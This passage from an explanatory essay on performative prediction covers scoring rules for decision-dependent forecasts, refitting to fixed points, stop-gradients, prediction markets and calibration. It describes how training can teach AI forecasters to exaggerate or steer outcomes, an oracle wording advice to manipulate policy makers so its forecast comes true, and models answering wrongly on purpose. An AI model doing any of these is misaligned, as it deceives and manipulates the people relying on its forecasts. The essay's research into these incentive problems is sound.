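Chen and colleagues change the payment by using the probability of each decision. The decision-maker looks at the forecasts, gives every action some chance, draws one at random and divides the forecaster's score by the chance that the drawn action had. With two actions that have chances d and 1 − d and expected Brier losses L₁ and L₂, the forecaster's expected loss is

d × (L₁ / d) + (1 − d) × (L₂ / (1 − d)) = L₁ + L₂.

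The chances of each action cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. It does best by forecasting honestly for both actions, as if the decision-maker were going to try each one.

The division is necessary. The next table again uses the two actions that succeed 50% and 25% of the time, with a decision-maker that takes the better-looking one 99% of the time and the other 1%.

| Forecasts for A and B | Ordinary expected loss | Expected loss after division |
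|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 0.249 | 0.438 |
| 20% and 25% | 0.189 | 0.528 |

Without the division, misreporting would pay unless the decision-maker took the worse-looking action at least 38% of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme can strictly reward honesty about every action unless every action has some chance of being taken. If two forecasters disagree only about an action that the decision-maker never takes, any given report earns both of them the same expected payment, so no scheme can give each a strict reason to report its own belief.

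The decision-maker therefore has to carry out some choices it knows are poor. For the actions above, a 1% chance of choosing the wrong one lowers the success rate by only a quarter of a percentage point. In the hospital example, extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%. Withholding it from 1% of 10,000 such patients would cause about 70 more deaths.

Halving a bad action's chance doubles the payment when the draw selects it, and Chen and colleagues prove that the decision-maker's worst-case loss has no limit if some action's chance can approach zero. If one forecast could cost at most $1 before dividing by the action's chance, and the decision-maker can afford $200, each action needs a chance of at least 0.5%. The average payment doesn't depend on the chances, so a decision-maker that cares only about the average should make its preferred action as likely as its budget allows.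 In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) let forecasters trade contracts instead of stating probabilities, with the same expected payoff.

The decision-maker can avoid large payments by taking bad actions more often. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives a strictly proper score for a decision-maker that chooses each action with probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. If the honest forecasts for two actions are 50% and 25%, the decision-maker takes the better one two-thirds of the time. No payment then exceeds 1.2 points, but the success rate falls from 50% to about 42%.

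Chen and Kash also consider a weaker goal, honesty only about actions the decision-maker might take, which doesn't require random choice. If the decision-maker always takes the action most likely to succeed, a suitable score gives 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure, where p is the forecast probability of success. This is the Brier reward plus one point for success, the same bonus that discouraged language models from answering wrongly on purpose. The score works because the evaluator has said which outcome it wants.

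Random choice suits an organisation that can draw lots and knows the odds, but it is much harder to apply to the public. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster that falsely predicts a severe jam on Route A, where traffic is hard to predict, so that every driver takes the more predictable Route B. To weight the score correctly, the evaluator would need to know the chance that drivers choose each route after each possible forecast. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of these weights exists.

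### Refitting to past outcomes

A developer may repeatedly collect recent outcomes, fit the forecast to them and publish the result, without ever asking which forecast would score best once people have reacted to it. Suppose the ticket site starts with records from before it published any forecasts, when 70% of concerts sold out. It publishes 70%, and 77.5% of the next batch sell out. It then publishes 77.5%, and the sell-out rate rises to 79.4%, then to 79.8% and 80.0% in the following rounds. With large batches, the site reaches the honest forecast without knowing anything about how fans react.

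Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), call the end point "performatively stable". A forecast is stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes it produced. Under a strictly proper score, a stable forecast is a fixed point. The forecast that scores best after allowing for its own influence is "performatively optimal". For the ticket site, the stable forecast is 80% and the optimal one is 95%. If the site published 95%, 83.75% of concerts would sell out, and refitting would lower the next forecast.

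Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that refitting converges if influence is mild enough and the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and that it can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. For a single probability, refitting converges if the slope of influence is between −1 and 1. In the Covid-19 example, people respond abruptly, and the forecasts alternate between 0% and 100% for ever. A forecast of 0% is followed by an outbreak, so the next forecast is 100%, which prevents the outbreak, so the one after that is 0% again.

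Conditional forecasts remove this difficulty. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the outcome is forecast-invariant and people take each action at least some of the time, a single refit gives the correct forecast and later refits don't change it. This assumes enough data and a model flexible enough to represent that forecast.

When there are several fixed points, the first forecast determines which one refitting reaches. In the bank example, any first forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and any above it leads to 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% would stay there, but the slightest error would move it away. The procedure doesn't favour calm or panic, and an AI trained this way has no reason to bring either about, but a poor first estimate could still leave depositors with the panic.

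### Stop-gradients

Developers usually train AI systems in many small steps, each in the direction that improves the score, which they call the gradient. For an influential forecaster, the rate at which the expected score changes with the forecast was

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The second term comes from the forecast's effect on the event. A stop-gradient makes the training software treat the event's probability as a constant, which deletes that term. The remaining term is zero only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p, so training can settle only there. At the ticket site's honest forecast of 80%, the deleted term is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and it pushed the forecast up towards 95%.

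Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same effect as a stop-gradient, without any special instruction. After a concert sells out, the software computes how a slightly different forecast would have scored, holding the sell-out fixed. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that the resulting training steps equal the stop-gradient steps on average.

Other training methods restore the missing term. In reinforcement learning, the system can forecast 80% for some concerts and 90% for others, and training then strengthens whichever forecast scored higher, which teaches the system to exaggerate. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a developer who tries many training set-ups and keeps the one with the highest total score would also select for steering, even if every set-up used a stop-gradient.

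Treutlein and Hudson also distinguish how a developer trains a system from what the system learns to do. A model trained on historical data gains nothing from steering during training, so it may never learn to steer, but it could pursue a different objective on new questions. They warn that a system searching for a fixed point might influence events in order to find one. In the Covid-19 example, an oracle that could add a paragraph of advice to its forecast might find wording that stops policy makers from reacting, which would make a forecast of 100% come true. They think the safest oracles predict only things they can't influence.

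Spreading influence across many forecasters has nearly the same effect as a stop-gradient. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market that publishes the weighted average of its traders' forecasts and pays each trader by a proper score. A trader with a small weight hardly moves the average, so its score depends almost entirely on accuracy. If ten equally weighted traders replaced the ticket site's single forecaster, the published average would be about 81%. With 100 traders, it would be 80.1%. This assumes that the traders don't coordinate and can affect sales only through the published average.

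### Calibration whatever the process

Refitting fails when people react abruptly, but some methods don't depend on how people react. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions can make them wrong. The 1954 papers by Simon and by Grunberg and Modigliani showed that correct forecasts can exist, but not how to find them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides a method, building on Foster and Vohra's 1998 result that a forecaster can stay calibrated even when an opponent picks the outcomes. A method that works against such an opponent also works when the forecasts themselves change the outcomes.

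One such method, K29, adds up past errors (outcome minus forecast) for each candidate forecast, giving more weight to errors made at nearby forecasts. If the total is positive even at 100%, past forecasts near 100% were too low, and the method forecasts 100%. If the total is negative at 0%, it forecasts 0%. Otherwise it looks for a forecast at which the total is zero. The new error then doesn't reinforce the old ones, whether or not the event happens. The accumulated error grows only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

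Perdomo turns any method of this kind into a fixed forecaster by running it for n rounds, then picking one of its n earlier rules at random for each new case. The calibration error falls in proportion to 1/√n, even if people don't react smoothly.

When no correct forecast exists, the guarantee can hold even though every forecast is badly wrong. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster could alternate between 50% and 50.1%, with an outbreak following every forecast of 50% and none following any forecast of 50.1%. An evaluator who groups the two numbers together sees outbreaks half the time and finds the record well calibrated, while one who separates them sees that every forecast was about as wrong as a forecast of 50% can be. So Perdomo's guarantee for K29 covers only tests that change gradually with the forecast.

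Perdomo then constructs a case in which a calibrated forecaster does as badly as possible on the Brier score. An event's true chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. Again no forecast is exactly right, but a random mixture of 50% and a number just above it passes every gradual test. Its expected Brier loss is 0.25, the same as guessing. A forecast of 0% would make the true chance 1%, and a forecast of 100% would make it 99%, so either would have an expected loss of only 0.01.

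Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should steer outcomes and not merely match them. That is reasonable if someone has decided which outcome to steer towards. If the event is an epidemic, announcing 0% lowers its probability to 1%, while the calibrated forecast leaves it at 50%. But the Brier score rates a forecast of 100% as highly as one of 0%, and announcing 100% makes the epidemic almost certain.
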